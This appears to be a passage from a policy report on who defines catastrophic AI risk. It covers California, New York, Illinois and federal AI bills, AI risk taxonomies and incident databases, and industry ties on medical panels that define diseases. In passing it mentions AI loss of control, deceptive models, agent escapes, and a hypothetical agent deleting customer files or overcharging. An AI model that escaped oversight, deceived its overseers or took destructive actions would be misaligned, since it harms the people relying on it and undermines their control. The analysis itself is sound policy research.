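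It is much less clear that the definition of catastrophic risk came from the companies. The legislature attributes its concerns to a report on frontier AI that the governor commissioned and to testimony at its own hearings. Companies often test for the dangers the legislature names (hacking, biological attacks and loss of control), but outside experts worry about them too, so the overlap doesn't show who influenced whom.

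The bill's drafts are better evidence of who controlled the definition. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the committee's later analysis gives the final figure of more than 50. Halving the number broadened the definition, which one would not expect if developers had controlled it.

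Other changes went the opposite way. The earlier definition referred to foundation models in general, while the later one referred only to frontier models. The earlier version also included independent audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that SB 53 became law after significant changes "at the behest of" wealthy and powerful developers. This is evidence that companies influenced the bill, but not that they wrote its definition.

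### How the definition spread

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which used the category "critical harm". According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, this meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property or money. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, Route Fifty reports, and legislators then won back a few stronger measures. Hochul signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

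The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost word for word. New York's findings also repeat the passage that credits companies with inventing the frameworks. New York took its category from California's law, so any influence that developers had on California's wording carried over to New York's.

Illinois followed in 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which uses the same definition. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that lawmakers modelled the bill on the other two at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a de facto national standard. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois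 Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

Companies have an ordinary reason to want uniform laws, since complying with one definition is cheaper than complying with three. But uniformity makes the definition harder to change. If Illinois now wanted to count fatal medication errors, it would have to depart from the other states' definition, and the lobbyists who had argued for a common standard could object that it was abandoning that standard.

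Illinois added yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. These could catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but they are much less likely to reveal a missing risk category, because the auditor's job is to check compliance with the Act.

The definition reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock, a specialist in AI law, says some of the draft's transparency provisions came almost verbatim from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk is also largely the same as SB 53's, except that the harm no longer has to arise from a single incident.

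That small omission could matter if the overcharging agent makes the same error in three separate billing systems, at a cost of $360 million each time. Each incident is well below the threshold in SB 53. Under the draft, a lawyer could try to add the three together to reach $1.08 billion, although the overcharging would still have to be a kind of conduct that the draft covers.

The draft might also make a harmless escape reportable, whether or not the agent deceived anyone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a "critical safety incident" would not require actual harm, and the draft drops the separate provision for deceptive models.

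### Who applies the definition and who may change it

Legislators wrote these categories and set their scope, but developers decide most of what falls within them. Under SB 53, each large developer chooses the thresholds it will use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. It is much easier to tell that a company failed to run a specific test than that it broke a promise to "consider appropriate testing." Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

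The laws also differ in who may revise the definitions.

| Law or draft | Single incident required | Time to report an incident | Who may revise the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | A state agency recommends changes to which models and companies the law covers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | 72 hours | A state office recommends changes to the law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | 72 hours | A state agency recommends changes to the law |
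| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | 15 days | A federal centre recommends changes, and the Commerce Department may update key definitions |

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, so the state will check whether its law applies to the right companies. The review does not have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", and nobody else has a duty to check whether the law covers the right harms. The New York and Illinois agencies may recommend any change to their laws in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029, but only legislators can amend the definition.

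The federal draft goes further by letting the Commerce Secretary update key definitions by regulation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If those definitions include "catastrophic risk", officials could add fatal accidents to it within months of a disaster, without waiting for Congress, and could remove a category just as easily.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

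On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. The company wanted Congress to turn the common parts of the three state laws into a national framework that would override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026) went through the proposal provision by provision in a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

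OpenAI named four kinds of severe risk: cyber threats; threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Misalignment appears in a later list of risks for companies to evaluate. Self-improvement is the main addition to the state definition, and none of the three states counts it as dangerous conduct.

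Khan calls the blueprint's narrow definition of "safety" its most consequential framing choice. The definition leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and harm to consumers, which most AI regulation addresses and which create continuing costs for companies that sell AI products. Khan considers the choice defensible because catastrophes come from the risks OpenAI included, but also convenient because it moves the burden from developers to government.

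Khan concedes that a narrow scope should also be easier to administer, since officials have fewer kinds of risk to evaluate. But nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement, which make up half the list. OpenAI also never defined "severe risk", although its proposals on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

Convenience is a fair criticism, but it doesn't explain the whole list. Loss of control and misalignment are faults in a developer's own product, and a company that only wanted to protect itself would probably not have volunteered them. A harm left out of a law on frontier risks can also still be illegal under another. The Great American AI Act draft, for instance, addresses some of these harms in other sections. It would raise the maximum fines for several kinds of financial fraud from $1 million to $2 million and require employers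 to disclose when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

The criticism is more serious when a narrow federal law also overrides broader state ones, because it can then remove existing rules as well as leave harms for others to regulate. Trahan's office states that the draft would leave general laws on civil rights, labour and consumer privacy in place. But for three years it would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated images, audio and video.

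Khan also warns that when an agency can update its own standards, the most technically capable party, here the industry, can keep influencing them. Khan proposes the usual federal procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, takes public comments and gives its reasons. The same procedure would suit a Commerce Department with power to rewrite the definitions.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. According to Khan, the framework proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block a model that failed or order the developer to withdraw it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release.

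In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the bill set the threshold for catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. These are essentially the numbers in the state laws. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill would make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Laws with the same definition of catastrophe can still differ greatly in strength, depending on what officials may do when a model meets it.

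### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three main proposals. Obernolte and Trahan had turned the part of their draft on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. Senator Adam Schiff had proposed the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had produced a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, after releasing an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

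All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before each release. The bills would move much of the classification of risk from developers to officials. Under SB 53, a company decides for itself whether a new model could pose a catastrophic risk and publishes a summary of its assessment. A regulator created by these bills could reach a different conclusion and act on it.

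None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's definition could remain in force beside a federal one. A developer might then have to assess the same agent under two official definitions. The federal definition would cover the hospital agent that misreads a unit only if it included fatal mistakes.

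## What developers, researchers and incident records each list

Each list so far has its own scope and headings, which makes it hard to compare what their authors noticed. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven categories to sort risks that developers describe, risks that researchers have catalogued, and harms that the press has reported. The emphasis differs considerably between the three sources, partly because of how the team collected and sorted the material.

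### Three sources in the same categories

The developers' risks came from model cards, documents that describe an AI model's uses and limits. In July 2024 the team downloaded 461,181 of them from Hugging Face and extracted 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates. The researchers' risks were the 967 entries then in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from other people's frameworks. The harms were the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, drawn from 4,406 media reports.

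MIT's researchers had already sorted their own entries by hand. For the model cards and incidents, Rao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o sort each item three times, and kept a category only if it came up at least twice.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40% with the next row | 27% |
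| System failures and limitations | 37% | About 40% with the row above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

About 81% of the developers' mentions concern bias or system failures, which are faults in their own models. The developers wrote more about these defects than about criminals, although people protecting their products might be expected to do the reverse. Rao and colleagues' explanation is that developers build and test models, so they report what testing shows, such as trouble with long texts. Those two categories also cover about half of the recorded incidents, including one in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

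Researchers wrote much more about harms that build up slowly, such as growing inequality or worse jobs. Rao and colleagues consider this foresight rather than a mistake, because such harms take years to appear and are hard to trace to an AI system.

Developers' lists and incident records differ most on malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The developer of one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which describes what the model can do but not who might be hurt.

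Security practitioners do nearly the opposite, since the Microsoft and OWASP lists are mostly about attackers. But attacks on AI systems, which those lists cover, made up 6% of the researchers' risks and only 1% of incidents. OWASP found a similar result when it checked prompt injection against its own incident data.

### How much the percentages prove

Only 14% of the model cards had a section on risk. About 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the template. Just 2,672 cards, or 0.6% of the total, had risk text that wasn't copied from another card.

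Copying probably doesn't explain the developers' emphasis. One popular paragraph could have been counted thousands of times, but Rao and colleagues report almost the same shares for the 2,863 distinct risks left after they removed duplicates. The developers' silence is a bigger problem, because a blank template doesn't show what a developer knows or worries about, and the study excluded companies' internal records. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, often an adapted version of someone else's, so these developers are a poor stand-in for the few companies that build the most capable agents.

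The three sources also cover different products. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository. The developer of a translation model, for example, has little reason to warn about deepfakes.

Some of the gap between researchers and incidents may come from how items were sorted into categories. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on MIT's entries, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. It placed 32 of the 967 risks (about 3%) under malicious use when MIT's researchers had put them elsewhere. If it sorted incidents the same way, that could explain a good part of the five-point gap in malicious use, although it may also have moved some risks out of that category. Many of these disagreements were reasonable.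 One entry, for example, described AI-generated content that could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data, so it could fit any of three categories.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use. This seems too strong for researchers, who gave it 17% of their entries. Share of mentions is also a poor test of whether a list is complete, since a framework that lists fraud once covers it as well as one that lists it ten times. The developers' 4% share is harder to dismiss, as is the gap in social and economic harm, which makes up 18% of the researchers' entries and 4% of incidents. Sorting errors of the size the team found could not produce differences that large.

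The data also predate the wide use of agents. AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1% of both developers' mentions and incidents, but a count that included the escapes and hacks of summer 2026 might be different. *agent-risk* (2026) begins a newer comparison of 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks with 30 agent incidents from 2025 and 2026, though that is too few incidents to give reliable percentages for seven categories.

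### The people who write the incident record

Rao and colleagues use the AI Incident Database to measure real harm, but people decide what goes into it. Members of the public and experts submit reports, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

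The contents of the AI Incident Database depend partly on where its editors look. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, explains that such clusters can come from following up earlier research or collecting older reports systematically. Earlier in the year, the editors reported concentrated searches of Balkan news sources for incidents they had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). This makes the database less dependent on English-language news, but a chart of incidents by country would show a jump in Kosovo that came at least partly from the editors' research.

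Journalists make the first selection of incidents. They can write about a robot that injures workers on a particular day much more easily than about accountants who gradually stop checking an agent's sums. The hypothetical deletion of 400 customers' files might never appear either, because the firm would have good reason to restore what it could and apologise privately.

There is no single agreed way to sort recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database displays the same events under several taxonomies, including MIT's and one based on technical causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 review by people who work on incident reporting, examined more than 750 incidents and two of these taxonomies. It concludes that uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

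The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also uses a language model to sort the database, but it places 35% of incidents under malicious actors, compared with 22% in the Rao study. Newer incidents explain much of the difference. The tracker's 35% is 426 incidents, which implies a total of about 1,220, or 350 more than Rao and colleagues had. About two-thirds of the newer incidents would have to be malicious for the two counts to agree on the older ones. The tracker's figure for 2025 is 57%, somewhat below two-thirds, so the two models may also have sorted some incidents differently.

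Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge in deepfake scams makes bias and system failures look less common, even if their numbers haven't changed. In *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises readers to treat such patterns as indicative because reporting is voluntary.

Incident records and risk taxonomies are not fully independent. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that many general taxonomies grew out of the need to label incidents. A taxonomy built that way will fit the incident record well and may have the same gaps.

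### How academics build a catalogue

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles risks from existing frameworks, which the MIT team found through a systematic search, followed by citation checks and consultation with experts. The team extracted each risk with its supporting quotation and page number, then classified it by cause and by type of harm. The classification by cause records whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The classification by type of harm has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

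The journal version of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026, almost 80% more than when Rao and colleagues used it. Combining so many lists catches risks that a single list would miss. When the repository first came out, even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL.

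Calling these "researchers' risks" is a simplification, because the frameworks include government and industry documents. Rao and colleagues also explain that MIT adapted the seven domains from a Google DeepMind taxonomy, making minor changes to its six categories and adding a seventh for system failures and limitations.

Without that seventh category, when Rao and colleagues sorted the developers' risks into DeepMind's original six, many technical faults had no obvious place and went under "representation and toxicity", which grew from 44% to more than 62%. That figure alone would have made developers seem even more preoccupied with offensive and biased output than they were. DeepMind's researchers had set out to classify ethical and social risks, so the gap doesn't suggest that they were hiding product faults. But it shows that when a category is missing, its events can inflate a category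 that means something else instead of going under "other", where someone might notice them.

The customer deletion fits easily into the MIT catalogue, which classifies risks by cause and by type. It is an unintentional harm caused by an AI system after deployment, and it belongs in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines as failing to perform reliably under varying conditions. That subdomain would also include a chatbot getting a sum wrong, so a firm can't learn much from the label about what to prevent.

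Such a catalogue also lags behind events, because it can include a risk only after someone has put that risk in a framework. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that the repository added a subdomain for risks from interacting agents in April 2025. MIT's team warned at the launch that the repository might not include every risk, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

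### Imagining risks job by job

One way to reduce the lag is to imagine failures before anyone reports them. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. They asked a language model for up to five ways an agent could cause harm in each task, whether through its own faults, its dealings with people or its wider effects. This produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated samples from their own occupations as fairly plausible, with an average score of 4.03 out of 5.

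The team added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study that tested live agents. They sorted everything under an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, adding new categories where none fitted. The result has 15 categories in four groups: mistakes in what the agent does, risks to people, risks to organisations and risks to society.

La Malfa and colleagues have a much more specific category for the customer deletion. "Erroneous actions" covers an agent that mishandles data, misreads a situation or carries out a task wrongly. They compared their categories with ten earlier classifications. Only two had a full equivalent of this one, and none had a full equivalent of "operational failures", which are disruptions to how an organisation runs.

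Using both imagined and recorded cases was worthwhile because each supplied something the other lacked. The category for geopolitical and security risks came entirely from recorded incidents. None of the 8,356 imagined scenarios fell into it, probably because the model focused on ordinary office tasks. But 21% of the scenarios were about people losing skills or no longer checking an agent's work, a gradual harm that incident databases are poorly suited to capture.

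La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages describe what the language model wrote, not how often anything happens at work. The model may also omit the same risks that existing lists omit. A second language model, used as a judge, rated the scenarios only 1.8 out of 5 for originality, though workers rated them about 3.

The team also asked 26 workers to sort risks using three taxonomies. When they used MIT's taxonomy, 52% of their choices went into one domain, system failures and limitations. A family doctor who had to classify a wrong prescription said that MIT's taxonomy emphasised the technical failure rather than the danger to the patient, though a hospital would need to record both.

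The test doesn't prove that the new taxonomy is much better. The taxonomy's creators ran the test, and workers rated the taxonomy only slightly easier to use than the generative AI taxonomy it was based on (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7). With each of the three lists, workers found a category for at least 96% of the risks. Workers also had less influence than the researchers, since they judged scenarios and tried out categories that the researchers had already drafted. The study isn't fully independent of the Rao study, because Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs worked on both.

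### An audit company compares the frameworks

La Malfa and colleagues looked for gaps in earlier lists by starting from jobs, while Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) started from audits in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They work for Eticas, which sells audits of AI systems and has assessed more than fifty. They compared eight of their categories with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks.

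Bias, privacy and security each had a close match in at least ten of the 18. Risks from agents had far fewer close matches. The EU's AI Act and NIST's general framework for managing AI risk matched them only weakly, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, didn't match them at all. The best coverage came mainly from documents written for agents, including OWASP's agentic list and the certification standard AIUC-1. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this to agents coming into use in roughly eighteen months, while laws and standards take years.

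Eticas's own table only partly fits this pattern. It also lists a close match with AIR 2024, a general catalogue that other researchers compiled from government and company policies. It lists no match between Eticas's agent category and MIT's repository, even though both cover conflicts between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another. Eticas's auditors made these matches by hand, and someone else might have found a smaller gap.

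Eticas benefits if buyers believe that complying with the law leaves their agents largely unexamined. It also publishes its main categories but withholds most of its testing methods and 38 of its 70 subcategories. A customer can therefore read that agents pose a distinct risk but may have to hire Eticas to learn how it would test for it. The finding could still be right despite this commercial motive. Gardhouse and Oueslati, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents* with one other person, separately concluded that the AI Act was "not ready for agents".

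Eticas's work as an auditor has shaped its list at least as visibly as its interests have. The company creates a subcategory wherever a single testing procedure applies, and splits a risk in two if it needs two methods. Auditors can use the resulting list, but it favours risks that they can test. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their taxonomy against NIST's twelve risks of generative AI, they found that it left out one, intellectual property, because a system audit can't settle questions of copyright or patents. They acknowledge this and advise users to consult another framework for that risk, as a company would need to do if its coding agent copied protected software.

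## Medicine: the panels that define diseases

Eticas sells audits, and its taxonomy favours risks that an audit can test. Medicine has much more evidence about the effects of commercial ties, because researchers have spent two decades tracing drug companies' payments to the doctors who define diseases. A drug company gains when a list gets longer, because each person who newly qualifies for a diagnosis is a possible customer, whereas an AI developer may want its product's faults left off a list.

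### How a professional body's manual gained official force

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the symptoms a person must have for each psychiatric diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association, a professional body with more than 39,200 physician members, has published the manual since 1952 but has no legal power to make anyone use it.

Early editions of the DSM described disorders in general terms and were meant partly to help collect statistics from hospitals and the census. The third edition, in 1980, introduced checklists so that doctors examining the same patient would agree more often. Major depression, for example, now requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks. Robert Spitzer, who led the 1980 edition, explained the choice of five by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", as Awais Aftab recalls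 in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026).

Other institutions also found the checklists useful. Insurers wanted a recognised diagnosis before they paid for treatment, and researchers wanted patients who met the same criteria so they could compare results. Drug regulators approve a medicine for a particular condition, so companies test psychiatric drugs on people who meet the manual's definition of that condition. Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012) note in *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* that the manual also influences court cases and the international classification of diseases that many countries use.

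A new category can therefore be worth a lot of money. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, the manual is central to approving new psychiatric drugs and to extending the period when a company can sell a drug without competition. In 2000, for instance, Eli Lilly won US approval to sell the active ingredient of its antidepressant Prozac under a second name, Sarafem, for premenstrual dysphoric disorder. The manual then listed that disorder only in an appendix of conditions needing more study.

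A diagnosis also affects drug advertising. The United States and New Zealand let companies advertise prescription drugs to the public, but only as treatments for approved diseases, according to *Industry influence on mental health research*. For example, a company can advertise a pill for major depression but not for sadness.

### Counting the ties

Panels of specialists draft the changes to each group of disorders, and a task force oversees the whole edition. Three studies have examined their ties to industry.

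The association published no financial disclosures for the fourth edition, DSM-IV, so Cosgrove, Krimsky and colleagues had to search for panel members' ties themselves. *Financial ties between DSM-IV panel members and the pharmaceutical industry* (2006) found that 95 of the 170 panel members they looked at (56%) had at least one tie to the industry. On the panels for mood disorders and for schizophrenia, every member did.

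The association then made disclosure compulsory for DSM-5, which came out in 2013. Cosgrove and Krimsky examined the disclosures of 141 panel members and the 29 task force members. They found that 69% of the task force had ties to drug companies, compared with 57% for DSM-IV. The panels with the most ties were again those for disorders that doctors usually treat with drugs first. For example, 83% of the panel on psychotic disorders had ties, as did all seven members of the panel on sleep disorders.

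The third study, *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis, Diianni and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2024), covers the people who worked on the 2022 revision of the text. By then, a US law required companies to report their payments to physicians, so the team could look up the amounts in a public database, Open Payments. Of the 168 contributors, 92 were physicians based in the United States. Companies paid 55 of them (60%) a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019.

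About 70% of that total was research funding, which typically pays for trials rather than adding to a doctor's income. One physician received less than $14 over the four years and another received $2.7 million, according to The Hospitalist (2024), so one person accounted for almost a fifth of the money. Meals were the most common kind of payment, but BioSpace's *DSM-5 Panel Members Received $14.2M in Industry Funding* puts their total at only about $89,500. A more serious concern is that 19 people received a total of $1.83 million for services such as speaking at company events. Bernard Lo, a medical ethicist, told The Hospitalist that doctors who promote products in this way are "basically salespeople".

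The three studies don't show a reliable trend, because they used different methods. The rise from 57% to 69% may partly reflect the new disclosure rule, which would have revealed ties that an outside search could miss. The 2024 study covered only US physicians. But in all three, more than half of the people examined had ties.

### The association's limits on industry income

While they worked on DSM-5, panel members could receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug company stock. Cosgrove and Krimsky found gaps in these rules. Members did not have to disclose unrestricted research grants or how much money they had received. They could also report fees from a company's speakers' bureau, which hires doctors to give talks about its products, as "honoraria". No member declared belonging to a speakers' bureau, but Cosgrove and Krimsky found from other sources that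 15% had publicly said they served on speakers' bureaus or company advisory boards. In an article for the AAUP, an association of American professors, Cosgrove noted that members could also return to industry work as soon as they left a panel.

The share of task force members with industry ties did not fall after these rules took effect. The limits may still have worked, because someone who cut their industry income from $200,000 to $9,000 would still count as having a tie. Without the amounts, nobody outside the association could tell whether the limits had reduced members' industry income.

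For the 2022 revision, the association halved the income limit to $5,000 for the people who made the final decisions. Davis and colleagues found payments to only two of the six task force members they could check, and BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry* gives the amounts as $196.02 and $792.67 over four years. That is one-third with ties, down from the 69% that Cosgrove and Krimsky had found for the DSM-5 task force. The share hardly changed among panel members, who were not subject to the same limit. Six people are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that a strict limit can work for the people it covers.

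The association published members' disclosures for DSM-5 on its website but kept those for the revision private. A spokesperson told The Hospitalist that a committee had reviewed every form, given extra scrutiny to text by people with relevant interests, and deleted anything that looked biased, but outsiders can't check this.

Publishing disclosures can also cause problems. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?*, a 2012 editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, asked whether disclosure might do harm, citing new evidence from social science. In a well-known experiment published by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers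 did not discount the advice enough.

Limits on panel members' industry income also have to be enforced. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which writes guidelines for treating cancer in the United States, has such a limit, but *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* found that one member received $561,856 in 2016 in the kinds of payment that the limit covers.

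Government advisers face stricter rules than the manual's authors. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains that federal rules prohibit advisory committee members at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, from joining meetings that could affect their own finances. An expert with stock in a company might therefore have to miss a meeting about its antidepressant, but could have sat on the DSM-5 panel that decided who counts as depressed. The panel's decision may well affect more patients, but the federal rules don't cover it because a private association made it.

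### Sixteen changes to disease definitions

Many documents besides the DSM define diseases. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, looked for the most recent US panel decisions on common conditions, from asthma to heart attacks. They found 16 publications on 14 conditions. Ten proposed changes that would classify more people as having the disease, one narrowed a definition, and the effect of the other five was unclear.

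The panels widened definitions in three ways. Some created a category for people who might become ill later, such as "pre-hypertension" for slightly raised blood pressure. Others lowered the threshold for a diagnosis, and still others adopted tests that find a disease earlier or in more people.

Fourteen of the 15 panels disclosed their members' interests, and on average 75% of the members had ties to industry. A member with ties typically had them to seven companies, which were usually active in the same market. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, each had ties to eight of the 11 people who created the category of pre-hypertension.

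Widening the definition of a disease can help patients. Earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure can lead people to change their habits or take a drug that prevents a stroke, and *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* accepts that there are many such cases. But for someone with a mild problem, the side effects, cost and worry may outweigh the benefit. Only six of the 15 panels mentioned any possible harm from their changes, and none assessed the harms rigorously.

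### Why the ties don't prove influence

Moynihan and colleagues say their data can't show that the companies' money caused the wider definitions, because they had no comparison group. If three-quarters of the leading specialists in a field have ties, then three-quarters of almost any panel will have them too, whatever it decides.

The figures for individual panels show the difficulty.

| Condition | Members with industry ties | Effect on the definition |
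|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes (2009) | None | Unclear |
| Rheumatoid arthritis (2010) | 17 of 35 (49%) | Widened |
| ADHD (2012) | 5 of 9 (56%) | Widened |
| Depression (2012) | 8 of 12 (67%) | Widened |
| Hypertension (2003) | 9 of 11 (82%) | Widened |
| Anaemia in kidney disease (2012) | 15 of 17 (88%) | Narrowed |
| Chronic lung disease (2011) | 12 of 12 (100%) | Unclear |

The one panel that narrowed a definition had more industry ties than most. Thirteen of its 17 members had ties to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition, so the narrower definition would have reduced the company's number of possible customers.

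Across the 14 publications for which Moynihan and colleagues give a figure, the average share of panel members with financial ties was about 72% where the definition widened and 73% where it did not clearly widen. These similar averages don't show that money has no effect, because the sample is small and too few panels were free of ties to allow much comparison. Leaving out the diabetes panel alone would raise the second average to 88%.

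Other explanations fit just as well. A more sensitive test for heart damage will find more heart attacks, whoever is on the panel. Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force, told The Hospitalist that money is a much smaller problem than specialists' attachment to their own subject. He thinks people who spend their careers on a diagnosis will always favour expanding it, even if nobody pays them. A similar professional habit leads security specialists to list attacks, but in medicine it makes the list of diseases longer.

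A better test would compare people who faced the same decision. If panel members with financial ties voted to widen a definition and their colleagues without ties voted against it, money would be a more convincing explanation. Moynihan and colleagues cite one study of this kind, on FDA advisory committees, which found no significant link between members' financial conflicts and the outcome of votes. To run this test on the DSM, outsiders would need to see the panels' votes and drafts. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not show whether payments affected any decision.

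### Whether panels need experts with ties

The main defence of these panels is that people with industry ties often know the most. A company that wants to test a new antidepressant will approach the leading researchers on depression, and so will an association that wants to define the disease. This fits the available evidence. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, cite a study in which the odds of receiving various industry payments were 41% higher for physicians who wrote guidelines than for those who didn't. If the defence is right, a ban on ties could exclude people who have run the trials and seen how patients respond.

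Cosgrove rejects this argument, telling The Hospitalist that every medical discipline has hundreds of experts without industry ties. The makeup of the manual's own panels partly supports her. Of the 92 physicians in the 2024 study, 37 had received no recorded payments, and the association evidently considered them qualified to take part. When it first named the DSM-5 task force, 8 of the 27 members reported no ties, according to Cosgrove and Bursztajn. But these figures don't show that every panel could find enough experts without ties, particularly a panel on a rare disorder.

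The defence is also stronger for some questions than for others. A doctor who has run drug trials probably knows more than most about who responds to a drug. But how long someone may grieve before a doctor should call it an illness is partly a question of values, and running trials gives a doctor no special authority on values.

Cosgrove and Krimsky propose a compromise in which experts with ties may advise a panel but not vote, and only if the panel can't find suitable people without ties. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, publish their reasons for appointing someone with a conflict of interest. *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) names a committee member with a conflict and explains that the Academies could not find another available person with equivalent experience, so anyone who knows of such a person can object.

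### Grief and major depression

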